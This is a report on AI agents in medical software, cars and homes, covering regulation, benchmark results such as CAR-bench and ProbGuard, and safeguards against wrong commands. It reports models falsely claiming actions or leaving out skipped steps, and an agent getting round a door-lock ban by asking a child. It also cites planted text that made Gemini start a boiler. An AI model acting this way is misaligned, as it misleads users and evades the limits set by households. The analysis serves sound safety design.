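In the United States, makers of medical devices have to meet the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software has to meet four criteria:

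- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as patient data and clinical references.
- It supports a clinician's decision and does not drive it.
- It lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

The wording of the last criterion comes from the law itself, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains. CITI Program, a training provider, says that software for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device.

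The January 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version it replaced. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. The head of the FDA presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI, but the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The regulatory status of agents therefore has to be worked out from the four criteria.

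The case for exclusion is good for an agent that summarises a record and links each statement to its source. It is weaker for an agent that drafts the potassium order if it shows the result only as "normal", because the doctor can't check how old the result is. An agent that places the order without approval would be very hard to fit within the criteria, because no clinician reviews anything before it acts. An agent that reads a heart monitor would fail the first criterion even if it only made suggestions. Utah's agreement doesn't change any of this, because a state can suspend only its own rules.

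In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. In the United States, software can be exempt from medical device law if a clinician can review its results, but the European Union has no such exemption.

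The Brussels assistant falls into class IIa, although it only answers questions and drafts text. The hospital used an exception for devices that a health institution makes for its own use, and notified the Belgian medicines agency. It must still meet requirements on safety, performance and quality management, but it doesn't have to go through the approval process for commercial products. Under the exception, the hospital can't supply the assistant to others, so a second hospital that wanted the same system would have to build its own or buy an approved one.

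## What may an agent do in a vehicle?

A car can contain two largely separate AI systems. A cabin assistant takes spoken requests and adjusts the climate, plays music, reads out messages or sets a route. A driving system steers, brakes and accelerates, either alone or under a driver's supervision. A mistake by the assistant usually makes a journey less pleasant, but one by the driving system can cause a crash within a second or two. What an agent can safely do in a vehicle therefore depends largely on how well the carmaker separates the two systems.

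### Separate computers

A modern car has dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that each run a system such as the brakes, the doors or the heating. They exchange short messages over networks inside the car. Carmakers usually put the screen and the assistant on one computer and the brakes and steering on others. A gateway between them passes on only approved types of message.

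When a driver asks for 21 degrees, the assistant sends a request to the climate controller, which changes the temperature if the value is within its limits. If the carmaker gives the assistant no way to send steering requests, it can't turn the steering wheel, even if the model makes a serious mistake.

This protection fails if an attacker gets past the gateway. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep's entertainment system over a mobile connection and from there reached its brakes and steering. Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

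### Cabin assistants on the road

On 30 April 2026, Google began replacing its older assistant with Gemini in cars that have Google's software built in, starting in the United States. Gadget's *Gemini anchors in-car AI* lists Ford, Honda, Nissan, Renault and Volvo among the makers of these cars. General Motors said that about 4 million of its vehicles would get Gemini, as Lacsina reported in *Google replaces Assistant in cars with Gemini AI*. GM also planned to launch its own assistant alongside Gemini later in the year, according to Walford (2026) in *GM to Build It’s Own AI in-Dash Assistant*.

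Tesla's assistant is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Electrek reports that Grok controlled no vehicle functions when it arrived in July 2025. By summer 2026 it could make calls, adjust the climate and open the glovebox. It can also handle email and complete online purchases for subscribers on the most expensive plan, according to Srugim's *טסלה משלבת את Grok ברכב*. TechRadar's *Ny Tesla-opdatering gør endelig Grok til den hjælpsomme assistent* notes that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen had assistants for car-related requests before Tesla did, and that many Chinese cars let people open the windows by voice.

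In *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026), Google gives the example of a driver who says "It's foggy and freezing in here", after which Gemini turns up the heat and switches on the defroster. But Google warns on a help page that nobody should rely on Gemini for safety-related matters while driving. Being able to see through the windscreen is a safety-related matter, so the warning is hard for drivers to follow even when they use Gemini as advertised.

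Gemini also answers questions using the owner's manual, and leaving out a warning could be dangerous. The *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) invited teams to build tools that find questions for which an owner's manual assistant omits a relevant warning. In its example, a user asks how to activate adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Nine teams registered and four submitted tools. Another language model judged whether a warning was missing, so some omissions may have gone undetected.

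### Requests that affect the driving

Some cabin assistants can already change how a car drives. Rivian's can switch the driving mode and raise or lower the car's body, according to Clubic's *L'ère des voitures intelligentes ?*. Both functions can affect how the car handles, though neither steers it, and a driver who didn't expect the change might react badly.

Setting a destination is a less obvious case. In an ordinary car, the driver decides whether to follow the route. Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025) describes how a driver can tell Grok where to go, and a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) will drive there. If the driver asks for Newport and Grok picks the wrong town of that name, the car may drive safely and legally to the wrong place. The driver has time to notice the mistake because the destination appears on the map.

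A driver would have less time to correct a mistake with a spoken instruction such as "turn right here". Clubic's *Grok s'apprête à prendre davantage de place dans les Tesla* reported in June 2026 that Musk had said Tesla would let drivers give Full Self-Driving such instructions in about three months. Srugim describes the connection between Grok and Full Self-Driving as still in development. For now, the driving system runs on its own algorithms. It is a "level 2" system, so the driver must supervise it all the time.

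The safest way to connect the assistant to the driving system would be for the assistant to pass on a goal and the driving system to decide whether and when it can reach that goal safely. If a passenger says "turn right here" and the street is one-way in the other direction, the car should drive on. This doesn't settle who may give instructions, since a child in the back seat can say the same thing.

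Several people may also share a car at different times. *VehicleMemBench* (2026) tests whether in-car agents can keep track of several users' changing preferences. The models operated the car's functions well when the researchers gave them the correct memories, but they struggled to build and search those memories themselves. An agent with this weakness could set the seat and temperature to another driver's preferences.

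### CAR-bench

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), the most detailed public test of cabin assistants, comes partly from BMW's research group. It simulates a car with 58 tools for functions such as navigation, charging, email, climate and lights. A language model plays the driver. The agent must follow 19 rules, including never using high beams and fog lights together, asking before it sends an email, and checking the weather before it opens the sunroof.

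The test has 240 tasks of three types. In 100 ordinary tasks, the agent has everything it needs. In 90 tasks, the researchers removed a tool, a setting or a piece of information, and the agent must say that it can't do what the driver wants. The other 50 are ambiguous. For example, a driver asks for a route to Paris but doesn't say which of three routes to take. The agent should first look for an answer in the car's own data, such as a stored preference for the fastest route, and ask the driver only if it finds none.

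An agent that opens the wrong window and then closes it again fails an ordinary task, because the unexpected movement could distract the driver.

Each model tried every task three times. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are 1 for success and 0 for failure, the two main scores for a task are

all three = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

at least once = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)

The table gives averages in percent for seven of the 12 configurations tested. All except GPT-4.1 reasoned before acting.

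| Model | Ordinary, at least once | Ordinary, all three | Something missing, at least once | Something missing, all three | Ambiguous, at least once | Ambiguous, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93 | 80 | 71 | 48 | 68 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 66 | 82 | 60 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 61 | 81 | 57 | 70 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 67 | 74 | 52 | 66 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 59 | 75 | 41 | 52 | 22 |
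| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 57 | 45 | 31 | 46 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42 | 36 | 60 | 37 | 28 | 12 |

No model solved even half of the ambiguous tasks every time. GPT-5 solved 68% of them at least once in three attempts but only 36% all three times, so its results were inconsistent on about a third of them. This inconsistency is a particular problem in a car, because a driver who has seen the assistant get something right will probably stop checking it.

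Kirmayr and colleagues examined tasks on which GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 often failed or were inconsistent. About 80% of GPT-5's persistent failures on ordinary tasks, and about 90% on ambiguous ones, came from acting before it had gathered the necessary information. GPT-5 could follow the rule to check the weather before opening the sunroof, but it did so only some of the time.

When something was missing, roughly 40% of the GPT-4.1 failures examined involved false reports of actions the model couldn't perform. In about 70% of GPT-5's failures, its response didn't mention a step it had been unable to carry out, such as the weather check. A driver would have no way to notice that omission, though they would notice if the sunroof stayed shut.

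The researchers reviewed GPT-5's failures and found that errors by the simulated driver alone had lowered the share of tasks the model solved in all five attempts by six to nine percentage points, depending on the type of task. The test also relies on the agent to obey the rules, whereas a real car would normally have separate software to block dangerous commands. But everyone in the test communicates by text, so the agents never have to understand speech over road noise or two people talking at once.

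### Writing the rules into the tools

A later competition suggests that much of the inconsistency is avoidable. *Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) describes the winning entry in a category limited to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI that had done poorly in the original test. Matveev moved every rule that needs no interpretation out of the model's instructions and into the tools. If the model tries to switch on the high beams while the fog lights are on, the tool applies the rule. The model also writes a short program for each request, so the system doesn't have to call the model after every step.

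Matveev's entry solved 18 of the 30 hidden tasks in all three attempts, compared with four for the organisers' basic agent running the same model. The runner-up solved more tasks at least once, 23 against Matveev's 20, but only 15 every time. With the much stronger GPT-5.5, Matveev's software solved 23 tasks at least once, but still 18 every time. The better model therefore helped the agent solve more tasks some of the time, but did not make it more dependable overall. With only 30 tasks, each one counts for 3.3 percentage points, so small differences could be chance.

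Matveev reports scoring 87.3% on a public set of tasks and 60.0% on the hidden ones. The hidden tasks were probably harder, since the basic agent also did badly on them, but rules written with the public tasks in view may have fitted those tasks too closely. Another entry, described in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), also used a language model to propose each action and fixed code to make the decisive checks.

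### Waiting and talking at 100 km/h

A car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 metres per second, so it covers about 56 metres during a two-second reply. The table applies the same calculation to delays measured in CAR-bench and the competition. A "call" is a single step by the model, and a request may need several.

| System | What the delay covers | Delay (seconds) | Distance at 100 km/h (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
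| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One call | 1.1 | 31 |
| Matveev's entry with GPT-OSS | A whole task | 3.1 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One call | 5.3 | 147 |
| Matveev's entry with GPT-5.5 | A whole task | 14.1 | 392 |
| GPT-5 | One call | 22.7 | 631 |

These delays depend on the servers and how busy they are. They become a risk if the driver looks at the screen to see whether anything is happening, though a driver who keeps watching the road can safely wait for a song or a restaurant recommendation. A slow reply can also arrive too late to be useful. At 100 km/h, a car could travel more than half a kilometre before GPT-5 begins answering a question about the next exit.

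Talking to a car can slow a driver's reactions even when both hands are on the wheel. In *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (2016), University of Utah psychologist David Strayer and colleagues studied 257 drivers using the voice systems of ten 2015 car models. They measured mental workload partly by how quickly drivers responded to a signal, and found it moderate to high. Five days of practice did not remove the problem. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which funded the research, reported that the distraction could last up to 27 seconds after a command ended, long enough to travel 750 metres at 100 km/h.

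Those systems were clumsier than today's, and drivers' workload rose as interactions became longer and more complex. A model that responds correctly to "it's freezing in here" the first time could well be less distracting than a menu. But Google also encourages drivers to brainstorm holiday activities with Gemini Live, its mode for open-ended conversation, which can last much longer than a command. Google's head of Android for cars told Gadget that Gemini keeps drivers' attention "where it matters most", but offered no measurements. A useful study would have the same drivers do the same tasks with an old voice system, with Gemini and with no assistant, and compare their reaction times and glances away from the road.

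Some tasks still require the driver to look at the screen and touch it. According to Google's *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android*, drivers will be able to order dinner through Gemini and confirm with a tap. The tap protects against unwanted orders. A spoken confirmation would spare the driver from reaching for the screen, but a passenger or the radio could more easily trigger it by accident.

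### Language models that help to drive

Some driving systems also contain a language model, but its job is very different from the cabin assistant's. A vision-language model takes in camera images and produces text about them. A vision-language-action model uses such images to produce a planned path or a control command. It may first describe the scene, pick out the objects that matter and reason about what they will do.

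A language model may help a vehicle handle rare situations. A system trained only on examples of driving may have had no example of a police officer waving cars across a solid line, or of a handwritten sign saying that the bridge ahead is closed. A language model has learned about police officers and closed bridges from text and pictures unrelated to the vehicle's cameras, so it may be able to work out what to do.

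Delay is much more serious here than in the cabin. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and a model takes half a second to describe the scene, the car covers seven of those metres before it begins to brake. *DriveVLM*, a 2024 design from Tsinghua University and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, therefore combined two systems. A vision-language model analysed the scene and proposed a rough plan, while a faster conventional system refined the path and kept reacting in the meantime. The fast system can brake for the child, but it may not be able to interpret the handwritten sign until the slower one has finished.

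Li Auto began putting a vision-language-action model into customers' cars in 2025. That November, XPeng, a Chinese rival, announced a version that turns images into actions without first translating the images into language. The two companies disagree about whether the language step is useful enough to justify the delay it adds.

One argument for keeping the model's written explanations is that people can read them. If the car brakes and the model writes "slowing for a pedestrian on the right", an engineer can check whether there was a pedestrian. But the text may not describe what caused the braking. The model could have reacted to a shadow and then produced the explanation that usually goes with braking. An unfaithful explanation is worse than none if investigators believe it after a crash and fix the wrong thing.

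Engineers can test a car's explanation for braking by replaying the scene with one detail changed. Suppose the explanation cites a pedestrian. If engineers delete the pedestrian and the car still brakes at the same point, the pedestrian was probably not the reason. If they delete a shadow and the car no longer brakes, the shadow is a more likely reason. This takes far more work than reading the explanation, and it only covers the scenes they choose to replay.

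### Harm with and without a failure

Car engineers divide safety problems between two international standards. ISO 26262 covers failures, such as a broken sensor, a memory error or a software bug that makes the brakes behave differently than designed. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The hazards rated worst require the strictest development and testing.

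ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has failed, but the design isn't good enough for the situation or someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. For example, a camera system with no faults can still misclassify a white lorry as sky. Engineers improve the design to handle situations they know are dangerous, and they test widely to find dangerous situations they hadn't thought of.

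Suppose a driver says "it's foggy in here" and the windscreen stays fogged. If the defroster's relay has broken, the problem falls under ISO 26262. If the assistant switched on the fog lights instead, every component worked correctly and the problem falls under ISO 21448. Most language-model errors are of this second kind, because a model can give a plausible but wrong answer while operating normally. It would be foreseeable misuse if a driver spent a motorway journey chatting with the assistant and stopped watching the road.

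ISO 26262 still applies to the computer that runs the model and to the controllers that receive its commands. ISO 21448 suits the model itself better but is hard to apply, because people can phrase a request in countless ways and the CAR-bench results suggest that a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time. Restricting the commands that can reach the car makes the standard easier to apply, since engineers can check every allowed command but not every possible sentence.

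### UN, American and British rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must monitor its performance on the road. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes this as a "safety case" approach, in which a structured argument with evidence shows that the system is safe enough. A manufacturer that used a language model for driving would have to cover the model's errors in its safety case.

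The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, countries that apply the rules accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. China is writing its own mandatory standards, which will add more detailed requirements to the UN rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

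UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the secretary of the UN working party responsible for them said January 2027. January is more plausible for the rules under the 1958 agreement, because that agreement normally gives its members six months to object.

The Korea Herald notes that the new rules don't cover systems that only assist a driver. They therefore don't apply to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), even when Grok chooses the destination, or to an assistant that only controls cabin functions. In April 2026, the Netherlands became the first country in Europe to approve the Tesla system, which it did separately from these rules, and Denmark later approved it too.

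In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls once a car is on sale. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. The American vote for the UN rules does not by itself change federal law.

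Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up an approval system in which a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. When an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for the way it drives. A driver using a level 2 system will not have this immunity, whether they turn the car with the steering wheel or by speaking to the assistant.

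## What can stop a wrong command before it reaches a device?

Suppose someone upstairs says "warm up the kitchen", and a household agent mistakenly writes a command to turn the hob on at full power. Nobody is in the kitchen, and a tea towel is lying on the hob. In a car, a gateway would block any type of command the carmaker had not approved. Homes have no standard equivalent, but the platform, the hob or a resident can still stop the command.

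### Keeping the device out of reach

The simplest safeguard is to leave the hob off the list of devices the agent can control. The agent then has no function it can call to operate the hob, whatever the model outputs and whatever text an attacker has planted in an email. Home Assistant users can choose one by one which devices an agent can control. Home Assistant also groups the functions it offers to outside agents into sets, some of which work only for administrators.

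Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used several such limits when they connected experimental agents to a live Home Assistant system. They wrote the agents' tools by hand, blocked access to the operating system and network settings, and left out all critical devices. The agents logged in with a temporary token that an authorised user could cancel at any time. When the researchers asked for restricted information, the agents tried to find it with the tools they had, but couldn't. A household therefore also has to consider what an agent could do indirectly, such as turning on an electric fryer through a smart plug that looks harmless on a list of devices.

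Google's Home MCP server applies the same limits in every home, including its ban on unlocking doors. Households can't remove these limits by accident, but they also can't add their own, because users don't grant access device by device. A family that trusts an agent with the lamps but not the oven would have to keep the oven out of Google Home.

The ban blocks a command, but an agent may be able to get the same result another way. Constantin notes that a connected agent can play spoken messages through a Google Home speaker, so an agent that can't unlock the front door could still ask a seven-year-old to open it. The ban would also have to cover any automation the agent is allowed to create, or the agent could write a rule that unlocks the door at six every evening.

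Google has also limited its Gemini phone app, which can't perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks and doors. In a blog entry, *1st November 2024*, the programmer Willison (2024) quotes Google's explanation that the app instead links to Google Home, where the user can operate the device directly. This takes a few extra seconds and leaves the decision to a person. But these limits didn't cover heating, and Nassi and colleagues later used planted text to make Gemini switch on a boiler.

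People who need the most help lose the most when an agent's access is limited. An agent that can open the front door, for example, is most useful to someone who can't easily walk to it.

### Checking each command by rule

A command check is software between the model and the device that uses fixed rules to allow, block or hold each command. For example, a rule might block a command to turn on the hob unless a sensor has detected someone in the kitchen in the past minute. This could prevent a fire if a tea towel had been left on the hob. The check adds almost no delay, and engineers can test it thoroughly because the same inputs always give the same result.

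A rule can use only the information that reaches it, such as the command, the time and the state model. If the agent sets the wrong bedroom to 19 degrees, the command looks normal. Similarly, the rule checker in Ghafouri's hospital experiment caught every skipped laboratory test but none of the wrong drug codes. Rules also block some useful commands. The kitchen rule would stop someone from starting the oven on the way home if the household applied it to all cooking appliances. Every exception for a case like this makes the rules harder to test.

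### Predicting danger from a series of actions

A rule that examines one command at a time can also miss a danger that builds up gradually. In *PROBGUARD*, Wang and Wei (2025) give the example of a household robot that puts water on to boil and leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Neither action is dangerous by itself. The safety requirement is that the robot may be away for at most ten minutes while the stove is on, but a rule that reacts at ten minutes leaves it no time to get back.

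Their system, ProbGuard, tries to predict the violation. An expert first chooses a few yes/no facts, here whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination of answers is a state. The researchers record 30 runs of a task and count how often the robot moves from one state to another. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

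P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of possible moves from i. Adding one to each count keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it didn't happen in 30 runs.

ProbGuard then calculates the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state. If that probability falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard either stops the robot or adds a warning to the model's prompt.

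In an invented version of the stove example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove on has a 70% chance of staying there at each step, a 20% chance of turning the stove off and ending the task, and a 10% chance of leaving. Once away, it has a 60% chance of returning, a 30% chance of staying away within the limit, and a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. If u is the probability of eventually exceeding it,

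u(kitchen) = 0.7 u(kitchen) + 0.1 u(away)

u(away) = 0.6 u(kitchen) + 0.3 u(away) + 0.1

The probability of becoming unsafe is 0.07 when the robot is in the kitchen and 0.20 when it is away, so the probability of staying safe falls from 0.93 to 0.80 when it leaves. With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would warn the robot as soon as it left. With a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard would not warn it until it had been away too long.

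The facts chosen in the example also don't distinguish one minute away from nine, so the robot is in the same state and the estimated risk is the same. Adding a fact such as "away for more than five minutes" would separate the two cases, but each new yes/no fact can double the number of states.

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model. The last two columns below show the change from the unmonitored agent in percentage points.

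| Response and threshold | Unsafe (%) | Completed (%) | Fall in unsafe | Fall in completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.63 | 59.38 | – | – |
| Stop, 0.3 | 29.17 | 48.96 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.35 | 41.14 | 19.3 | 18.2 |
| Stop, 0.7 | 5.20 | 20.31 | 35.4 | 39.1 |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.60 | 10.42 | 38.0 | 49.0 |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.07 | 47.74 | 26.6 | 11.6 |

Stopping the agent prevented roughly one task from being completed for every unsafe outcome it prevented, and more than one at the strictest setting. Warnings prevented far fewer completions per unsafe outcome avoided, but they depend on the model to change its plan, and about one run in seven was still unsafe.

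Wang and Wei don't report false alarms for the household tasks, but the completion rates give some indication of how common they were. Without monitoring, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100%, which suggests that each run counted as one or the other. If so, the strictest setting prevented more than four in five of the safe runs from finishing. Wang and Wei did measure false alarms in a driving simulator, whose software was not a language model. The false-alarm rate on safe drives was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. At 0.3, however, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before an actual violation.

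The delay is small enough for a home. Calculating the risk takes about 430 milliseconds per decision, but ProbGuard can calculate it for every state in advance and then look up the answer in under 50 milliseconds. The lookup figure applies to models with up to 32 states, enough for only five yes/no facts. The risk estimates are less certain. Being 95% confident that an estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability would take between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs for the household models, rather than 30. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the chosen facts capture everything relevant to what happens next.

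It is also unclear how much prediction adds to a good fixed rule. Wang and Wei found that ProbGuard used 12% less text than AgentSpec, a rule-based checker, but they give no unsafe rate for AgentSpec on the same tasks. A rule that the robot must turn off the stove before leaving the kitchen might work as well as prediction.

### Taking a fresh reading

A rule about who is in the kitchen works only if the information is current, so the command check can read the relevant sensor again just before it releases the command. If the state model still places someone in the kitchen who was there ten minutes ago, the new reading can show that they have left.

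As with the potassium result, how old a reading can acceptably be depends on how quickly what it measures can change. A room temperature reading is usually still useful after five minutes, but a reading that shows someone in the kitchen can be wrong five seconds later. Even a reading taken one second before the hob comes on can't show that the person will stay, so the system has to keep checking if the hob is on for half an hour.

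A new reading doesn't help if the sensor can't detect the problem. A kitchen motion sensor won't detect the tea towel, just as the bedroom sensor didn't detect someone asleep. A second kind of sensor is more useful, but the two may disagree. Deciding in advance what should happen then is safer than leaving it to the model. For a hob, the rule can be to keep it off whenever the sensors disagree. Extra readings use battery power and add a short delay. A kitchen camera that could detect the towel would also record everyone who cooks there.

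### Trying it in a simulator

The platform could also run the command on a simulated copy of the home, such as SimuHome, and block it if the result breaks a rule. This is most useful for automations, which can interact with one another. A simulation could show that a new automation turns on the heating just after an older one opens the windows.

The simulation would miss anything nobody had entered, such as the towel. Keeping the copy up to date takes work, and a household would gain little from simulating a lamp. But a minute of simulation is little time to spend on an automation that runs every day for a year.

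### Asking a person

A confirmation holds the command until someone approves it, and its wording affects whether that person notices a mistake. Suppose someone upstairs asks for the kitchen to be warmed up, and the model chooses to turn on the hob. They would say yes to "Shall I warm up the kitchen?", because that is what they asked for, but "Turn on the hob at full power? Nobody is in the kitchen" would show them the mistake. The platform should therefore write the question from the command it is about to send, not from the model's description of it.

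Asking a person to confirm a command, however clearly, doesn't help if they know no more than the agent. Someone at work may approve turning on the hob without remembering the towel they left on it. For dangerous actions, requiring a button press on the device is better because the person pressing it can see the hob. This also prevents a remote attacker from approving the command, but it means no one can control these actions remotely.

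Waiting for a person to approve a command can itself be dangerous. If a sensor detects a burst pipe at 3 a.m. and the agent asks whether to close the main water valve, the kitchen may flood while everyone sleeps. Closing the valve is easy to reverse and usually does little harm, so the agent should close it and then tell the household. Any sprinkler system should have a separate valve that the agent cannot control.

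### Limits inside the device

A limit built into the device works even if all the software that sends it commands has failed. An induction hob heats only when it detects a pan, so a mistaken command to turn it on would not heat a towel left on top. Many electric heaters have a cut-out that disconnects the power when they overheat. Hospital infusion pumps often store a maximum rate for each drug and reject anything higher.

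These limits also protect against commands that bypass the agent's platform, such as those from the manufacturer's app. But a device has little information about its surroundings. A pump can reject a rate that would be dangerous for any adult and still accept one that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys. A heater's cut-out can't detect that a baby in the room is already too warm. Better hardware also costs money, and a household that buys from ten makers may get ten different sets of limits.

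### Choosing a safe state

A safe state is the condition a device should fall back to when control fails or someone withdraws it. For a hob, this is almost always "off". But switching off a heater during a hard frost could freeze the pipes or endanger an elderly resident. Holding the house at a modest temperature would be safer if the heater's own thermostat still works.

A front door has no single safe state, because it should stay locked during a burglary and open during a fire. Some electric locks open when they lose power and others stay locked, so either design is wrong in one of these cases. Most of the conflict can be avoided by keeping the outside locked and fitting a mechanical handle that always opens the door from the inside, so the agent doesn't need to detect a fire. This doesn't help firefighters get in, and it can let a confused resident walk out at night, so some homes will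 also need a key box or a door alarm.

An infusion pump's safe state depends on the drug. Stopping an opioid may save a patient who is barely breathing, but stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure may kill a patient within minutes. When setting up the pump, a nurse or doctor has to choose whether it will stop or keep running if the connection fails, because there may be no time to decide afterward.

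### When the model is unreachable

Most household assistants depend on a model that runs on a company's servers. If the internet connection fails, a new request may go unanswered. A failure halfway through a task is worse. An agent might turn on a hob and plan to turn it off 20 minutes later, but the second command never arrives.

The remedy is to send one command with a time limit, such as "on for 20 minutes", and let the hob run the timer itself. Commands should also expire if they can't reach the device promptly. Otherwise, a request to turn on the heater at breakfast could take effect in the afternoon, when the connection has returned but everyone has gone out.

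Google tells users that its routines are only for convenience and warns them not to create one that could cause injury if it fails to start or stop. Routines can depend on the internet, the home's Wi-Fi, and services run by Google and the device makers. The warning is sensible, but users may not realise that it applies to a routine as ordinary as turning off a heater at bedtime.

Sending commands over the home network, as Google's local path does, removes one of these dependencies, but it doesn't help if a remote model has to interpret the request and can't be reached. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez point out that running the model at home would solve this problem, but they ran out of memory when they tried it with their open models and had to use a hosting service. Smaller models fit on ordinary computers but make more mistakes.

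An agent that is still running may also struggle to handle a failure elsewhere. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's best result on 25 of their failure cases was an F1 score of 48.6 out of 100. The same model scored 47.0 without the repeating loop of reasoning and action, a difference well within the margin of error of about ten points. These scores are far too low for an agent to be the only protection during an outage. Wall switches and thermostat dials are more dependable if they work without the platform.

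### Different rules for different commands

No household would tolerate all of these safeguards just to control a lamp. The right combination depends on how bad a mistake could be and whether someone can reverse it before it does harm.

| Command | Can a later command undo it? | Possible harm | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a lamp on or off | Yes, immediately | Usually slight | Act, then report the change |
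| Set a thermostat | It can reset the temperature but not undo hours of cold | Slight for most adults, serious for a baby or frail person | Act within a range set by the household, and ask outside it |
| Unlock the front door | It can relock the door but not undo a burglary | Serious | Ask someone with authority over the door, then relock it soon afterwards |
| Turn on a hob | It can cut the power but not undo a fire | Possibly fatal | Require a press on the hob, with an automatic time limit |
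| Change an infusion pump's rate | No, once the drug is in the vein | Possibly fatal | Draft the change for a nurse to check and enter at the pump |

A lamp needs little protection because someone in the room will notice a mistake and can correct it immediately. A thermostat changes a room slowly, which leaves time to correct most errors, but someone asleep may not notice, so its settings are limited to a fixed range. A command to a door or hob can cause harm before anyone knows about it, so a person has to approve it first. The pump needs the strictest rule because even a quick correction can't remove the drug already delivered.

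The rules apply to individual commands, not whole devices. Turning off a hob should need no approval, while turning off a pump may need as much care as turning it up. The same command can also need a stricter rule in some homes than in others. Turning off a hall lamp is trivial in most houses, but it could cause a fall where someone with poor eyesight uses the stairs at night.

### From one home to a million

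Even good safeguards let some mistakes through, and the total becomes large across many homes. Take an invented home where an agent carries out 50 actions a day and one command in 1,000 is unsafe:

50 × 365 / 1,000 ≈ 18 unsafe commands a year

If fixed rules stop 90% of these, about 1.8 a year remain. If confirmation stops 80% of those, about 0.37 a year remain, or one every two to three years. That may be tolerable in a single home, depending on what the command does, but across a million homes it comes to 365,000 a year, or 1,000 a day. A million homes is plausible for a large platform, since Google's *Empowering service providers and hardware partners with Gemini for Home* puts the number of devices its software can reach in the hundreds of millions.

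Confirmation probably works less well on commands that get past the rules than on others, because both safeguards may rely on the same wrong information. Multiplying the two rates doesn't account for this. Suppose someone has labelled the plug for an electric fryer "kitchen lamp". The rules allow the agent to turn on a lamp, and the resident approves when asked about a lamp. If confirmation stops only 40% of what the rules miss because of shared errors like this, the total triples to about 1.1 million a year. The fryer's own thermostat would still work, because it doesn't use the label.

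Habit would also raise the figure. If residents had to confirm every command that passed the rules, each would answer about 50 questions a day, and only one in 10,000 would concern an unsafe command. Few people would keep reading carefully after months of correct requests. If they caught 20% of the unsafe commands instead of 80%, about 1.5 million a year would get through across the million homes. Residents would find the questions easier to take seriously if they had to confirm only the two riskiest commands a day. If those included all the unsafe commands that the rules missed, one question in 400 would concern an unsafe command.

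The yearly total also doesn't show how the failures might be spread over time. Homes on the same platform run the same software, so a faulty update could cause the same mistake in all of them on one day. One unsafe command in each of a million homes would equal almost three years' worth at the original rate. If the company first released the update to 10,000 homes and watched for problems, it could limit the initial number of unsafe commands to about 10,000.

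## Which general rules apply, and who answers for harm?

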